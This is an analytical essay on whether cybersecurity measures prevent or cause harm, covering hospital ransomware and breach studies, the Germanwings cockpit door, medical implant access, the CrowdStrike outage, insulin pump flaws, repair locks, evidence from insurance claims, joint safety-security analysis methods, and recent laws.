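In a 2021 survey, almost a quarter of health care organisations that had recently suffered a ransomware attack said that death rates had risen afterwards, according to The Verge Today's *Hospitals say cyberattacks increase death rates and delay patient care*. Censinet, a cybersecurity company, sponsored the survey.

The respondents could hardly have known whether deaths had risen. About seventy extra deaths across 163 hospitals is less than half a death per hospital, and chance alone changes a hospital's monthly deaths by much more than that. Someone who has lived through weeks of chaos may sincerely believe that more patients died, and may be right, but the survey measures only that belief. It also has no comparison group of hospitals that weren't attacked, where some staff would also say that deaths had risen.

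Staff are much better witnesses to particular failures. Straw and colleagues searched Reddit and found 184 posts about harm to patients during attacks. One described a baby who died after staff mistook the mother's heartbeat on the monitor for the child's. Another described a man who died while nobody could reach a doctor. The posts are anonymous and unverified, and their number depends on who uses Reddit. Official reports can miss incidents because staff usually file them through the same computers the attack has disabled. Some posters also said their employers had discouraged them from reporting.

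A count of hospital deaths in the month of an attack also misses harm to survivors and harm that appears later. Saif Abed, a doctor who advises on cybersecurity, told SC Media that the attention to mortality is misplaced and that worse outcomes among survivors matter more. One study in the review found that the rate of pressure ulcers among hip fracture patients rose from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent after an attack. A delayed cancer scan might harm a patient years later.

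### From deaths to security measures

A successful attack on a hospital's computers harms patients and probably kills some of them. The evidence for this part of the slogan is stronger than any from factories or water utilities. But Neprash and colleagues compared hospitals under attack with hospitals that were not, so their study can't show whether a particular password rule or backup system saves lives.

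Securing a system does not automatically prevent harm to patients, as the attack on the Düsseldorf hospital shows. The attackers got in through a known flaw in remote-access software. The hospital said it had installed the manufacturer's fix as soon as it came out, months before the attack, but the intruders may already have been inside. Installing fixes promptly is good advice, but it might not have helped that hospital.

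Some measures might save patients without stopping any attacks, such as printed medication lists or regular practice at working on paper. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Neprash has begun a study with $2.4 million from the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors at attacked hospitals will be asked what helped them keep treating people.

The death estimates put a rough ceiling on what prevention could have achieved at the time. Suppose a measure had halved successful attacks at every American hospital from 2016 to 2021. If the estimate of 69 to 76 deaths is right, the measure would have saved about six of these Medicare patients a year. The 163 attacked hospitals were about 4 per cent of the national total, so this is roughly one life a year for every 700 hospitals. The benefit would be larger if it included other patients, and larger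 still if attacks are now more frequent or more severe. But a measure that slowed treatment enough to cause one extra death a year across several hundred hospitals could cancel the benefit without any single hospital being able to detect it.

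## When security measures cause harm

Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) believe that security changes have done this kind of harm on a larger scale in American hospitals. They combined the federal database of data breaches (the theft, loss or unauthorised viewing of patients' records) with official quality figures for 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Of these hospitals, 311 had a breach, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates, study finds*. In the three years after a breach, the wait for an electrocardiogram, which doctors use to recognise a heart attack, grew by up to 2.7 minutes, and the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points.

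Guidelines allow ten minutes for the electrocardiogram, so the delay is more than a quarter of that time. The researchers compared the rise in deaths to losing about a year's progress in heart-attack care, HIPAA Journal reports. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), an earlier version of the study, cites a national figure of about 556,000 hospital stays a year for heart attacks. If the 311 hospitals treated an average share of these patients and the rise applied to all of them, about 200 more people would die each year. The estimate for ransomware was 69 to 76 deaths in six years, though it covered only some Medicare patients.

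A hospital's response to a data breach might slow treatment even when the breach itself doesn't. Only 23 of the 264 breaches in the earlier version were hacking or IT incidents, and losing a laptop doesn't normally delay care. Federal officials can investigate a breach and oversee corrections, which may include longer passwords, extra login steps and computers that log out sooner, according to Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care*. In it, Johnson argues that the timing suggests these remedies are the cause, because the delays and deaths kept rising for about three years.

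### Did the remedies cause the deaths?

The researchers had no record of which hospitals changed their logins, or when. Johnson acknowledged that they could not tell what caused the delays or which security measures might be responsible.

For deaths, the timing is also a weaker clue than it looks. The government publishes each hospital's mortality as an average over 36 months, so one bad year raises the published figure for three years. In the earlier version, the figure was 0.34 points higher in the first year after a breach, 0.45 in the second and 0.36 in the third. By the fourth year the difference was no longer statistically significant. A single bad year straight after the breach would produce nearly the same pattern, but mortality in that year would have to rise by about 1.1 points, from roughly 15 per cent. (The earlier version also speaks of 34 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 patients,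 which is ten times what its own percentages imply.)

Some of the checks support the researchers. Before the breaches, mortality at the affected hospitals followed much the same trend as at other hospitals. The result also held after they accounted for surgical complications and other signs of careless treatment, which makes it less likely that bad management caused both the breaches and the deaths. But large breaches had no greater effect than small ones, even though they would presumably lead to stricter remedies.

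Choi and Johnson chose to study deaths from heart attacks rather than heart failure or pneumonia, partly because heart attacks need urgent treatment and partly because a preliminary analysis had shown a link with breaches. Picking an outcome because it shows a link makes a false alarm more likely. With three independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent instead of the usual 5. Their result still holds after a simple correction for this, so the choice weakens the evidence but doesn't overturn it.

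A bigger problem is that a 2.7-minute delay seems too short to explain the deaths. Dutch cardiologists reported in 2004 that each 30-minute delay in reopening a blocked artery raised a patient's risk of dying within a year by about 7.5 per cent. At that rate, a delay of 2.7 minutes would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a death rate of 15 per cent. Slow electrocardiograms could be a sign that the rest of patients' care was slower too, but nobody measured it.

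*Cybersecurity implications for hospital quality* (Dameff, Pfeffer and Longhurst, 2019) pointed out that the comparison hospitals were probably tightening their security as well. If security measures do slow treatment, the study would have underestimated the harm, because patients in both groups would have been affected. Dameff and his colleagues still agreed with the researchers that attacks on critical hospital systems were probably a bigger threat to patients than the controls added after a breach.

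### The opposite result in Florida

*Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (Chen, Chou and Peng, 2025) found that care improved after a breach. It also used difference-in-differences, but with individual patient records.

| | Choi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,025 across the United States | 12 in Florida |
| Years | 2012–2016 | 2013–2017 |
| Data | Yearly figures for each hospital | 1.3 million admissions through emergency departments |
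| Speed of care | Electrocardiogram up to 2.7 minutes later | Admission 34 minutes sooner; main procedure about four hours sooner |
| Heart-attack deaths | Up to 0.36 points higher within 30 days | 1 point lower in hospital |
| Suggested reason | Cumbersome security | Better computer systems |

The Florida data are more detailed, but they cover only 12 hospitals, and 1.3 million patients can't make up for that because a breach affects a whole hospital. If one of the hospitals opened a new heart unit in the year after its breach, thousands of patients would benefit, and the improvement could look like an effect of the breach. The fall in heart-attack deaths is also only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.06 to 2 points. And deaths in hospital can fall because patients go home sooner, whereas deaths within 30 days include those who die at home.

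Both studies could be right. New logins might slow everyone down at first, while a better records system might help for years. Hospitals do seem to spend more on IT staff after a breach. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) found that Californian hospitals that had a breach raised this spending by 84 per cent between 2012 and 2016, compared with 24 per cent at other hospitals. That money could have paid for tiresome security checks, faster access to test results, or both. Lee and Choi found no significant change in productivity, but they measured it by the financial value that a hospital added, which need not fall when a few patients wait longer.

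*Data Breach Information, Hospital Financing, and Patient Outcomes* adds a reason to be careful about the comparison group. It finds that after a breach, fewer patients had to return to the affected hospitals than to others in the same county, except where the breach was a hack. But some patients had switched to those other hospitals, where care got worse, and this can make the affected hospitals look better by comparison even if their own care did not improve.

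These studies can't show whether security changes killed or saved anyone, because none of them recorded the changes. A hospital chain could learn more by introducing a new login system at its hospitals in random order and comparing how long patients wait for an electrocardiogram before and after each switch. A difference in waiting times would be detectable within months, unlike a difference in deaths.

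### Delays at the keyboard

Security measures can slow medical care. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and watched hundreds of medical workers. One doctor's dictation system logged out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. The doctor estimated that this used up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. At another hospital, nurses could not log in if they were still logged in on another computer. A nurse who discovered this after putting on a sterile gown for surgery had to take it off or shout for a colleague to find the other computer.

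Staff respond by working around the controls. Koppel and colleagues saw passwords taped to medical devices, and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. At one hospital, staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Staff get little protection from a control they have defeated, and they may still lose time to it when the workaround fails.

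These examples don't show how often delays injure people. Some of the controls also protect patients directly. Koppel and colleagues mention doctors who ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a coworker had left another patient's record open. Automatic logout would prevent some of those mistakes.

Johnson suggests an emergency override, named "break glass" after the old fire alarms. A doctor who lacks permission to see a record can open it anyway by declaring an emergency, and the system logs the event for later review. The log can deter misuse but not prevent it, so the override works well for curious staff who fear discovery and badly against an intruder with a stolen password, who will be gone by the time anyone reads the log. Staff can also come to rely on the override. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined access logs from Norwegian hospitals in 2006 and found that staff used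 it so often that it had become routine. Checking the log then takes a lot of work, and a real abuse is easy to miss.

Letting staff tap a badge against the keyboard shortens an ordinary login, which an override for records doesn't do. But anyone who finds or borrows the badge can use it until its owner reports it missing.

### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required large airliners to have cockpit doors that resist bullets and forced entry. American officials agreed with their advisers that the doors' safety risks were small compared with the threat of hijacking.

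The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, explains how the cockpit door lock worked on a Germanwings Airbus. A crew member outside typed a code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit, and a pilot opened the door with a switch. If the pilots had collapsed, the crew could type an emergency code instead. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds, and if nobody reacted, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could refuse entry by moving the switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary. Without that option, a hijacker could have got in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code.

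On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Less than half a minute later, the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, the recorder picked up a keypad request to enter the cockpit, then calls, knocking and finally violent blows on the cockpit door. The aircraft hit a mountain about ten and a half minutes after the door closed, killing all 150 people on board.

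The emergency code could not have helped as long as the co-pilot was willing to refuse it. The designers had allowed for pilots who could not respond and for intruders outside the door, but had not fully considered a hostile pilot inside. There had been a warning 16 months earlier, when a captain alone in the cockpit of a Mozambican airliner flew it into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. That recording also included knocking and attempts to get in.

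Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that two authorised people always be in the cockpit, so that a flight attendant could open the door if one pilot left. The BEA thought this would make it harder for a suicidal pilot to crash the plane but would not always prevent it, since pilots had crashed airliners in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994 with another pilot beside them. The rule also puts an extra person within reach of the controls. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017.

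The BEA also considered changing the door. A fingerprint reader or a key would let a pilot back in, but a hijacker could use force to exploit either. Moving the door back to enclose a toilet would let pilots leave their seats without leaving the secure area, but passengers would lose a toilet. The BEA recommended not changing the door because it considered attacks from outside more threatening.

That judgement may well be right, but it depends on the same sort of unknown rate as the break-even point for the pressure vessel. The two crashes killed 183 people in the 14 years after 2001, or about 13 a year. Even if an ordinary door would have saved all of them, reinforced doors would save more lives overall if they prevented one attack as deadly as those of September 2001 every 230 years. However, passengers have become much readier to fight hijackers and airports search people more thoroughly,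 so the absence of such attacks can't all be due to the door.

The hardened cockpit door can also protect passengers from a disturbed pilot. In 2012 the captain of an American airliner began to talk incoherently, left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code. The first officer kept control of the aircraft, asked passengers to restrain him and landed safely. The kind of lock that made the Germanwings crash possible probably helped here, because the dangerous pilot was outside the cockpit.

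### Getting into an implant in an emergency

Halperin and colleagues noticed a similar conflict with medical implants. A patient who collapses abroad may need help from a doctor who has never seen the implant. If only the patient's own clinic can access it, the doctor can't read its records or correct its settings, and the patient may die before the doctor finds somebody with the password.

One solution is to make the protection removable. In 2008, Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno proposed that patients wear a small device that makes the implant ignore unauthorized programmers. An ambulance crew could take the device off, and the implant would then accept any programmer. This default is fail-safe medically because the implant becomes accessible when the device is missing, but it is weak security because an attacker can also remove the device and a patient may forget to put it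 on.

Masoud Rostami, Ari Juels and Farinaz Koushanfar suggested in 2013 that an implant should trust whoever can touch the patient. The doctor's programming device measures the heartbeat through the skin, and the implant checks that the signal matches its own reading. A stranger across the room can't easily take that reading. Someone sitting next to the patient might be able to, but that person could also hurt the patient without any electronics. The check needs extra hardware and some battery power, and the doctor needs a programming device that supports it.

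A strong magnet already works as a cruder override. Holding one over the device stops most implanted defibrillators from giving shocks and makes most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate. A doctor without the password can therefore stop a faulty defibrillator from shocking a patient repeatedly. But doctors can't use a magnet to adjust the device's settings, and an attacker who gets close enough can use one too.

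There seem to be no confirmed deaths from an implant that locked out a doctor. That is little evidence of how safe a lock would be, because the implant Halperin and colleagues tested had no effective lock.

### Security software that stops the computer

Security software often needs deep access to a computer to watch for attackers, so a mistake in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon program that made Windows computers around the world crash and restart repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians often had to repair affected computers by hand.

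That day the American Hospital Association (2024) reported that some hospitals were delaying, diverting or cancelling procedures and that some emergency call centres were down. Other hospitals had little or no disruption.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware, so they could measure the outage's effect on hospitals (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were patient-facing, such as fetal monitoring, access to scans and the portals where staff read medical records, and more than half were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent of outages lasted more than two days.

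The scans were made from outside, so they could not show whether doctors had another way to see a record. Tully and colleagues also didn't check each hospital for Falcon, and their method would count some ordinary breakdowns. But ordinary breakdowns can't explain most of the outage, because one type of connection that normally failed about six times a day failed 128 times on 19 July.

The study has no data on injuries or deaths, but it counted outages at 759 hospitals, far more than the 163 hospitals that Neprash and colleagues counted in six years of ransomware attacks. The outages were much shorter, so each probably did much less harm. If the 759 hospitals had as many Medicare patients each as those in the ransomware study, and the outage raised those patients' risk of dying by a twentieth as much, it would have caused about 16 deaths. The twentieth is a guess, and 16 deaths would be too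 few to detect among the thousands of people who die in American hospitals every week.

A supplier can limit this kind of accident by sending each update to a few computers first. The crashes in July 2024 were obvious within minutes, so trying the update on 1% of machines and waiting a few hours would have spared most hospitals. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. The drawback is that the remaining machines lack the new protection during the wait. That matters little for a routine update but could be serious when attackers are already using the flaw that the update addresses.

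Windows could also start without the security program after the program has crashed several times. A hospital would get its computers back sooner, but an attacker who learned how to crash the program could use the same feature to disable it. The security software at the Polish heating plant would have been little use in December 2025 if the intruders had been able to disable it this way.

### Updating a pacemaker

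Sending an update to a few patients first would be less reassuring for an implant, because the most serious failures are too rare to appear in a small trial. When the FDA approved a security update for 465,000 pacemakers in 2017, it published the rates of problems that the manufacturer had seen in earlier software updates. The last column shows how many of the 465,000 pacemakers would have each problem at those rates.

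| Problem during the update | Earlier rate | Expected number in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old software restored | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Patients had to have the pacemaker update done in a clinic. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a simple backup mode. The FDA suggested that patients who depend heavily on their pacemakers go somewhere that could pace the heart by other means, so that a complete loss of function would not necessarily be fatal. It also asked doctors to discuss the risks with each patient at the next regular visit.

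If the pacemakers would last another seven years, the update would have to prevent more than two complete failures a year among the 465,000 patients to outweigh the 14 it might cause. Nobody knew of any attacks. But the calculation would change quickly if somebody published an easy method of attack, and clinics can't update hundreds of thousands of patients overnight. A patient who waits avoids a small, known risk now and accepts one that is probably smaller but could grow.

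Replacing the pacemakers would have been much worse. An American registry found in 2010 that 4 per cent of patients had a major complication after a replacement operation. At that rate, about 18,600 of the 465,000 people would have had one. The FDA advised against replacement.

### A security flaw that patients wanted

Some older Medtronic insulin pumps accept radio commands from anyone who knows the pump's serial number. In 2011 the security researcher Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that an attacker could use the radio link to change the dose, and too much insulin can kill.

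Other people with diabetes saw the same flaw as an opportunity. At the time, a patient with a pump and a glucose sensor had to read the sensor and adjust the pump by hand, even at night. Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and others built a small computer that did both every few minutes, and in 2015 they released the design as OpenAPS. The flaw allowed it to control older Medtronic pumps. Medtronic had blocked such control in newer models, so patients looked for second-hand pumps that still had the flaw.

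The best evidence on open-source dosing comes from a randomised trial in New Zealand, which Mercedes Burnside, Lewis and colleagues published in 2022. They assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes either to automatic dosing or to a pump and sensor without it. After six months, the automatic group's blood sugar was in the target range for about three hours and 20 minutes more each day than the other group's, a difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9 to 19). Neither group had a case of severely low blood sugar or of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. The trial was too short and too small to measure deaths or long-term complications, but doctors expect fewer complications when blood sugar stays in range.

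The trial, however, used a pre-production version of the DANA-i, a Korean pump that a phone can control over Bluetooth, rather than an old Medtronic pump. The result therefore supports the dosing software but not the security flaw. It also suggests that patients can have both the software and a secure pump, since a pump can accept instructions from software the patient has authorised while rejecting a stranger's.

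For several years, though, many patients had no such pump. If Medtronic had secured the older models from the start, these patients would have had to wait for a commercial automatic system, which did not reach the American market until 2017. Waiting would have harmed some of them a little every day, to prevent an attack that might never have happened. When the FDA warned about the old pumps in 2019 and Medtronic recalled them, the agency knew of no confirmed harm from the flaw.

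Automatic dosing also has risks, and an open link lets patients install bad programs as well as good ones. A month before that warning, the FDA reported that a patient had needed medical treatment for an overdose after combining an approved glucose sensor with unauthorised software.

The FDA responded by creating a new category of pump that accepts commands from separate, approved controllers over a secure connection. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a dosing program that grew out of the patients' work. These steps remove most of the conflict, but the clearance came eight years after OpenAPS. The manufacturer and the FDA also decide which programs a patient may use, so patients who want to try a newer one still have a reason to look for an insecure pump.

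### Locks against repair and inspection

Many manufacturers lock the software in their products against the owner. Some of these locks prevent dangerous changes, such as disabling the shutdown on an industrial machine. They can also keep out a mechanic or someone who wants to check the manufacturer's claims.

In 2015, American researchers and car owners asked for permission to get past the locks on vehicle software, which copyright law otherwise forbids. The US Environmental Protection Agency objected because owners might retune their engines and increase pollution. Two months later, the agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States to cheat on emissions tests. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution from these cars would cause about 59 early deaths.

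The lock should not be blamed for those deaths. Engineers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, which required no access to the software, and a researcher allowed to read the code might not have known what to look for. Inspection could still have helped, because other researchers found the cheating instructions when they analysed the engine software two years later. The lock was designed to stop owners from tampering and did not protect against the company that held the key.

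Software locks can also take machines out of service. In 2022 several trains in south-western Poland would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Hackers hired by the workshop reported that the trains' software contained instructions to disable a train that had spent time at a competitor's premises. The manufacturer, Newag, denied adding the instructions and accused the hackers of endangering safety. Passengers could not use the trains, but nobody reported an injury.

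Hospital technicians may need a password or an electronic key from the manufacturer to test or recalibrate a broken ventilator. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some complained that they had to wait for the company to do work they could have done themselves. No study seems to have counted patients harmed by such waits. There is also little support for the claim that independent repairers endanger patients. The FDA reviewed that claim in 2018 and found too little evidence to conclude that there was a widespread problem. It considered independent repairers essential to American health care.

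A manufacturer can reduce the conflict by giving qualified repairers their own keys, recording what they do, and letting outside researchers read the software without being able to change it on a working machine. But somebody could steal or misuse each extra key. A key that expired with the contract might have stopped Vitek Boden in Maroochy Shire, but it would also stop an honest technician who arrived to repair a pump a day after the key expired.

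## Do security controls and rules lower harm in practice?

A lock that delays an honest technician may still be worth having if it keeps out enough attackers. Insurers have measured a similar effect in cars. Around 2021, thieves in the US began targeting older Hyundais and Kias that lacked an immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Videos on social media showed how to steal them. By February 2023, the US road safety regulator had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

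That month the manufacturers began releasing a software update that stops a locked car from starting unless a key is in the ignition. They told insurers' researchers which cars had received it and when. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared updated cars with the rest over 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the model, the state, the driver's age and other differences. Updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims, and 52 per cent fewer claims large enough to suggest that the whole car was stolen. But they had 50 per cent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in and then couldn't start the engine.

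Owners chose whether to get the update, and careful owners may have been more likely both to get it and to park in safer places, which would exaggerate the benefit. But thefts of cars without the update also fell, especially in late 2024. If they fell because the update led thieves to give up on both makes, the comparison understates its effect. The analysts did not study injuries. If fatal crashes rise and fall with thefts of whole cars, updating every car in time might have prevented about four of the eight deaths.

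Researchers seldom get such a good comparison for factories, water utilities or hospitals, because nobody gives them a list of which sites have a security measure and when they adopted it.

### What each control blocks

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) is the broadest collection of evidence on controls, the field's word for security measures. It covers 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that related controls to what happened to real organisations. Most of the studies concern office computers. For industrial systems, the insurance group Marsh McLennan used a decade of breach and claims data to model how much five controls could reduce financial losses. Dragos published the report in August 2025. The table gives the closest comparison for each of the main controls.

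| Control | Step in an attack that it blocks | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing equipment from the internet | Finding and reaching the controller | Insurance claims 5.58 times less likely after "hardening" in general |
| Separating networks | Moving from the office to the plant | Modelled financial risk 17% lower with a "defensible architecture" |
| Strong authentication | Using a stolen or guessed password | Account break-ins 99% lower, but claims only 1.44 times less likely |
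| Updates | Exploiting a known flaw | Claims 33% more likely with one critical flaw left open |
| Physical switch | Loading a new program | Apparently none |
| Tested manual operation | None: it limits the damage afterwards | Only for incident response planning: modelled financial risk 18% lower |

Taking equipment off the internet works early in an attack, before passwords matter. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the water controllers attackers reached in July 2026 were connected directly to mobile modems with no firewall. Where staff still need remote access, CISA recommends a secure gateway that checks each user. But a gateway is also a computer on the internet and can have flaws. One insurer found that organisations with exposed gateway devices made by Fortinet were three times as likely to make a claim.

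Strong authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. It protects an individual account very well, but in a study of insured organisations it ranked last of eleven controls. One explanation is that organisations may not protect every account. If one protects 95 per cent of its 200 accounts, an intruder can still try the other ten. The insured organisations may also have faced more skilled attackers.

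Security updates suit offices better than industrial plants. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues point out that safety engineers ideally certify a system and then leave it unchanged, whereas a secure system may need an update the day after it goes into service. A plant can reduce this conflict by choosing which updates to install, because attackers only ever use about 5 per cent of known flaws. CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers have used.

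A physical key switch protects a controller only if it is in the right position before an attack. Once the Triton malware was inside a safety controller, it was designed to accept further changes whatever the key's position. Manual operation doesn't keep attackers out, but it helps during an attack and also when a controller breaks.

### What insurance claims can show

Most of the claims studies compare organisations that have a control with organisations that don't, without adjusting for other differences between them. In one study of ransomware victims, 69 per cent of those with strong authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Strong authentication doesn't help restore locked files, so the difference is probably because organisations that use it are also better prepared in other ways.

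The size of an organisation can matter far more than its defences. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and websites a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3 per cent.

The figures for industrial systems are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The law firm Reed Smith lists the modelled reductions in financial risk for five controls, which range from 12 per cent for secure remote access to 18 per cent for incident response planning. A company that adopts all five can't expect the combined total of 78 per cent, because companies with one control often have the others and the same avoided losses may be counted several times. Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns* adds that incidents go unreported in some regions and that larger companies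 have more incidents.

In a separate Marsh McLennan study, organisations with strong response plans were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident, according to TechIntelPro. This result is especially hard to interpret because a plan comes into use only after something has gone wrong. The plan may stop a small incident from becoming serious, or it may just be a sign of a well-run company.

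Commercial interests also affect this evidence. Microsoft and Google supplied the data on their own login systems, and Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring that ranked third among the five industrial controls. Reassuringly, the two measures that performed best in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reducing exposure and updating promptly, are mostly routine IT work rather than products.

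Even perfect data on cyber insurance claims would leave out most injuries, because cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury. If an attack burned a worker, the claim would probably fall under a different policy.

### From fewer intrusions to fewer injuries

A control can stop most intrusions and prevent few injuries. Suppose 100 intruders try to get into a group of plants. Ninety are opportunists, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone, and ten are skilled attackers, each with a one-in-100 chance. Without any control, the expected number of injuries is

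90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.109.

A control that stops every opportunist but no skilled attackers cuts intrusions by 90 per cent and expected injuries by only about 8 per cent.

Some real controls also work less well against determined attackers, though the difference is less extreme. In Google's data, a login check tied to the user's device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with a deceptive message but 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

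Manual operation, by contrast, stops no intrusions, so a study that counted only intrusions would show no benefit from it, even though it might prevent more injuries than a better password. Ranking controls by insurance claims is therefore a poor way to judge which one protects people best.

### Analysing accidents and attacks together

Engineers can analyse whether a control blocks a route to harm even without data on injuries. Many use a *fault tree*, which starts with an accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. An *attack tree* maps the steps an attacker takes in the same way. The simplest way to combine the two is to attach an attack tree to each event in the fault tree that someone could cause deliberately.

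The pressurised vessel bursts only if the pump keeps running and both the shutdown system and the relief valve fail. The shutdown system fails if a part breaks or an intruder disables it, and an attack tree under the second event lists the ways an intruder could do so. The engineer then looks for the smallest combinations of events that cause a burst. In this example, every combination includes a failed relief valve, so an attack through a computer can't cause a burst on its own.

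Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently, as Kolb and colleagues explain. In a fault tree, if two independent faults have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of at least one is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. If two routes of attack have those same chances of success, an analyst using an attack tree normally takes the larger figure, 0.3, on the assumption that the attacker picks the best route. An attacker who has time to try both may have a higher chance of success.

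STPA-Sec, a method that William Young and Nancy Leveson published in 2013, starts from the losses that a system's owner wants to avoid. A team that includes security specialists and operators lists each command in the system and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. For example, if starting a pump at 7 bar is dangerous, it is dangerous whether a programming error or an intruder causes it. The team can then require a circuit that cuts the pump's power at that pressure, which protects against both.

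STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely an attack is, so it can't show which protection to buy first. In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević also note that it leaves out confidentiality and how protections weaken over time.

Engineers can put the results of either method into a safety case that covers attacks as well as faults. Little research has examined whether this makes systems safer. Gleirscher and Kugele's *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) surveyed reusable designs and arguments for safety cases and found a lack of research on how these improve safety claims and on how security affects safety. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) studied how companies use the equivalent documents for security, largely through workshops, interviews and focus groups.

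Lisova and her co-authors reviewed 33 joint methods from 2012 to 2017 and recorded how each paper had tested its method.

| Type of test | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Case study | 15 |
| Worked example | 12 |
| Sketch of the idea only, including the original STPA-Sec | 5 |
| Empirical study | 1 |

Only five of the 33 came from industry. In this field's case studies, researchers usually apply the method to a description of a system, so even the 15 case studies don't show that anyone built a safer machine. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies among their 14 methods, and the biggest example they list had 24 gates. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* reviewed 68 methods and found that few papers reported any validation. Forty-nine of the methods did not deal with conflicts between safety and security, although dealing with them is the main reason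 to analyse the two together.

The numbers in these methods are mostly opinions. Of the 19 methods Sun and colleagues compared, 15 relied on experts' judgement alone. Newer work has not changed this much. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025) reviewed 213 publications and found that researchers had barely analysed how safety and security help each other. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) tested a new set of tools by asking experts for their opinions at a two-hour workshop.

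No survey reports a method that reduced accidents. Lisova and her co-authors nevertheless write in their abstract that "a connected safety-critical system is not safe if it is not secure". They treat this claim as a reason for the research, but none of the 33 papers tested it.

### What the law now requires

Governments have acted without waiting for such tests. The table covers five laws and the main family of industrial standards.

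| Rule | Dates and status | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, for road vehicles | In the EU, new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024; the United States does not apply it | The manufacturer has a certified system for managing cyber risks, and has assessed and reduced those of each vehicle type |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for connected medical devices | Applications to the FDA since 29 March 2023 | A plan for flaws found after sale, reasonable assurance that the device is secure, updates, and a list of its software components |
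| EU Machinery Regulation, "protection against corruption" | From 20 January 2027 | Connecting another device cannot create a hazardous situation; critical software and data have protection against accidental and deliberate corruption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for most other products with software | In force since December 2024; reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | No known exploitable flaws at sale, secure default settings, and security updates during a support period |
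| Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | Originally August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delays to December 2027 and August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and resistance to tampering, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| IEC 62443, for industrial control systems | Voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it | The system meets the requirements of a chosen security level; the four levels assume increasingly capable attackers |

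None of these rules requires proof that injuries will fall, and no published evaluation seems to have measured fewer injuries under any of them.

An evaluation of Regulation 155 could compare cars from before and after its starting dates. But no deaths from remote attacks on cars have been confirmed, so there would be almost no harm for the regulation to reduce. Some of its drawbacks are easier to see. For example, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's electronics did not comply.

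Section 524B will take years to have its full effect, because hospitals keep using devices that the FDA cleared before 2023. If infections or dosing errors fall in the meantime, researchers will struggle to tell whether new devices, better training or something else caused the drop.

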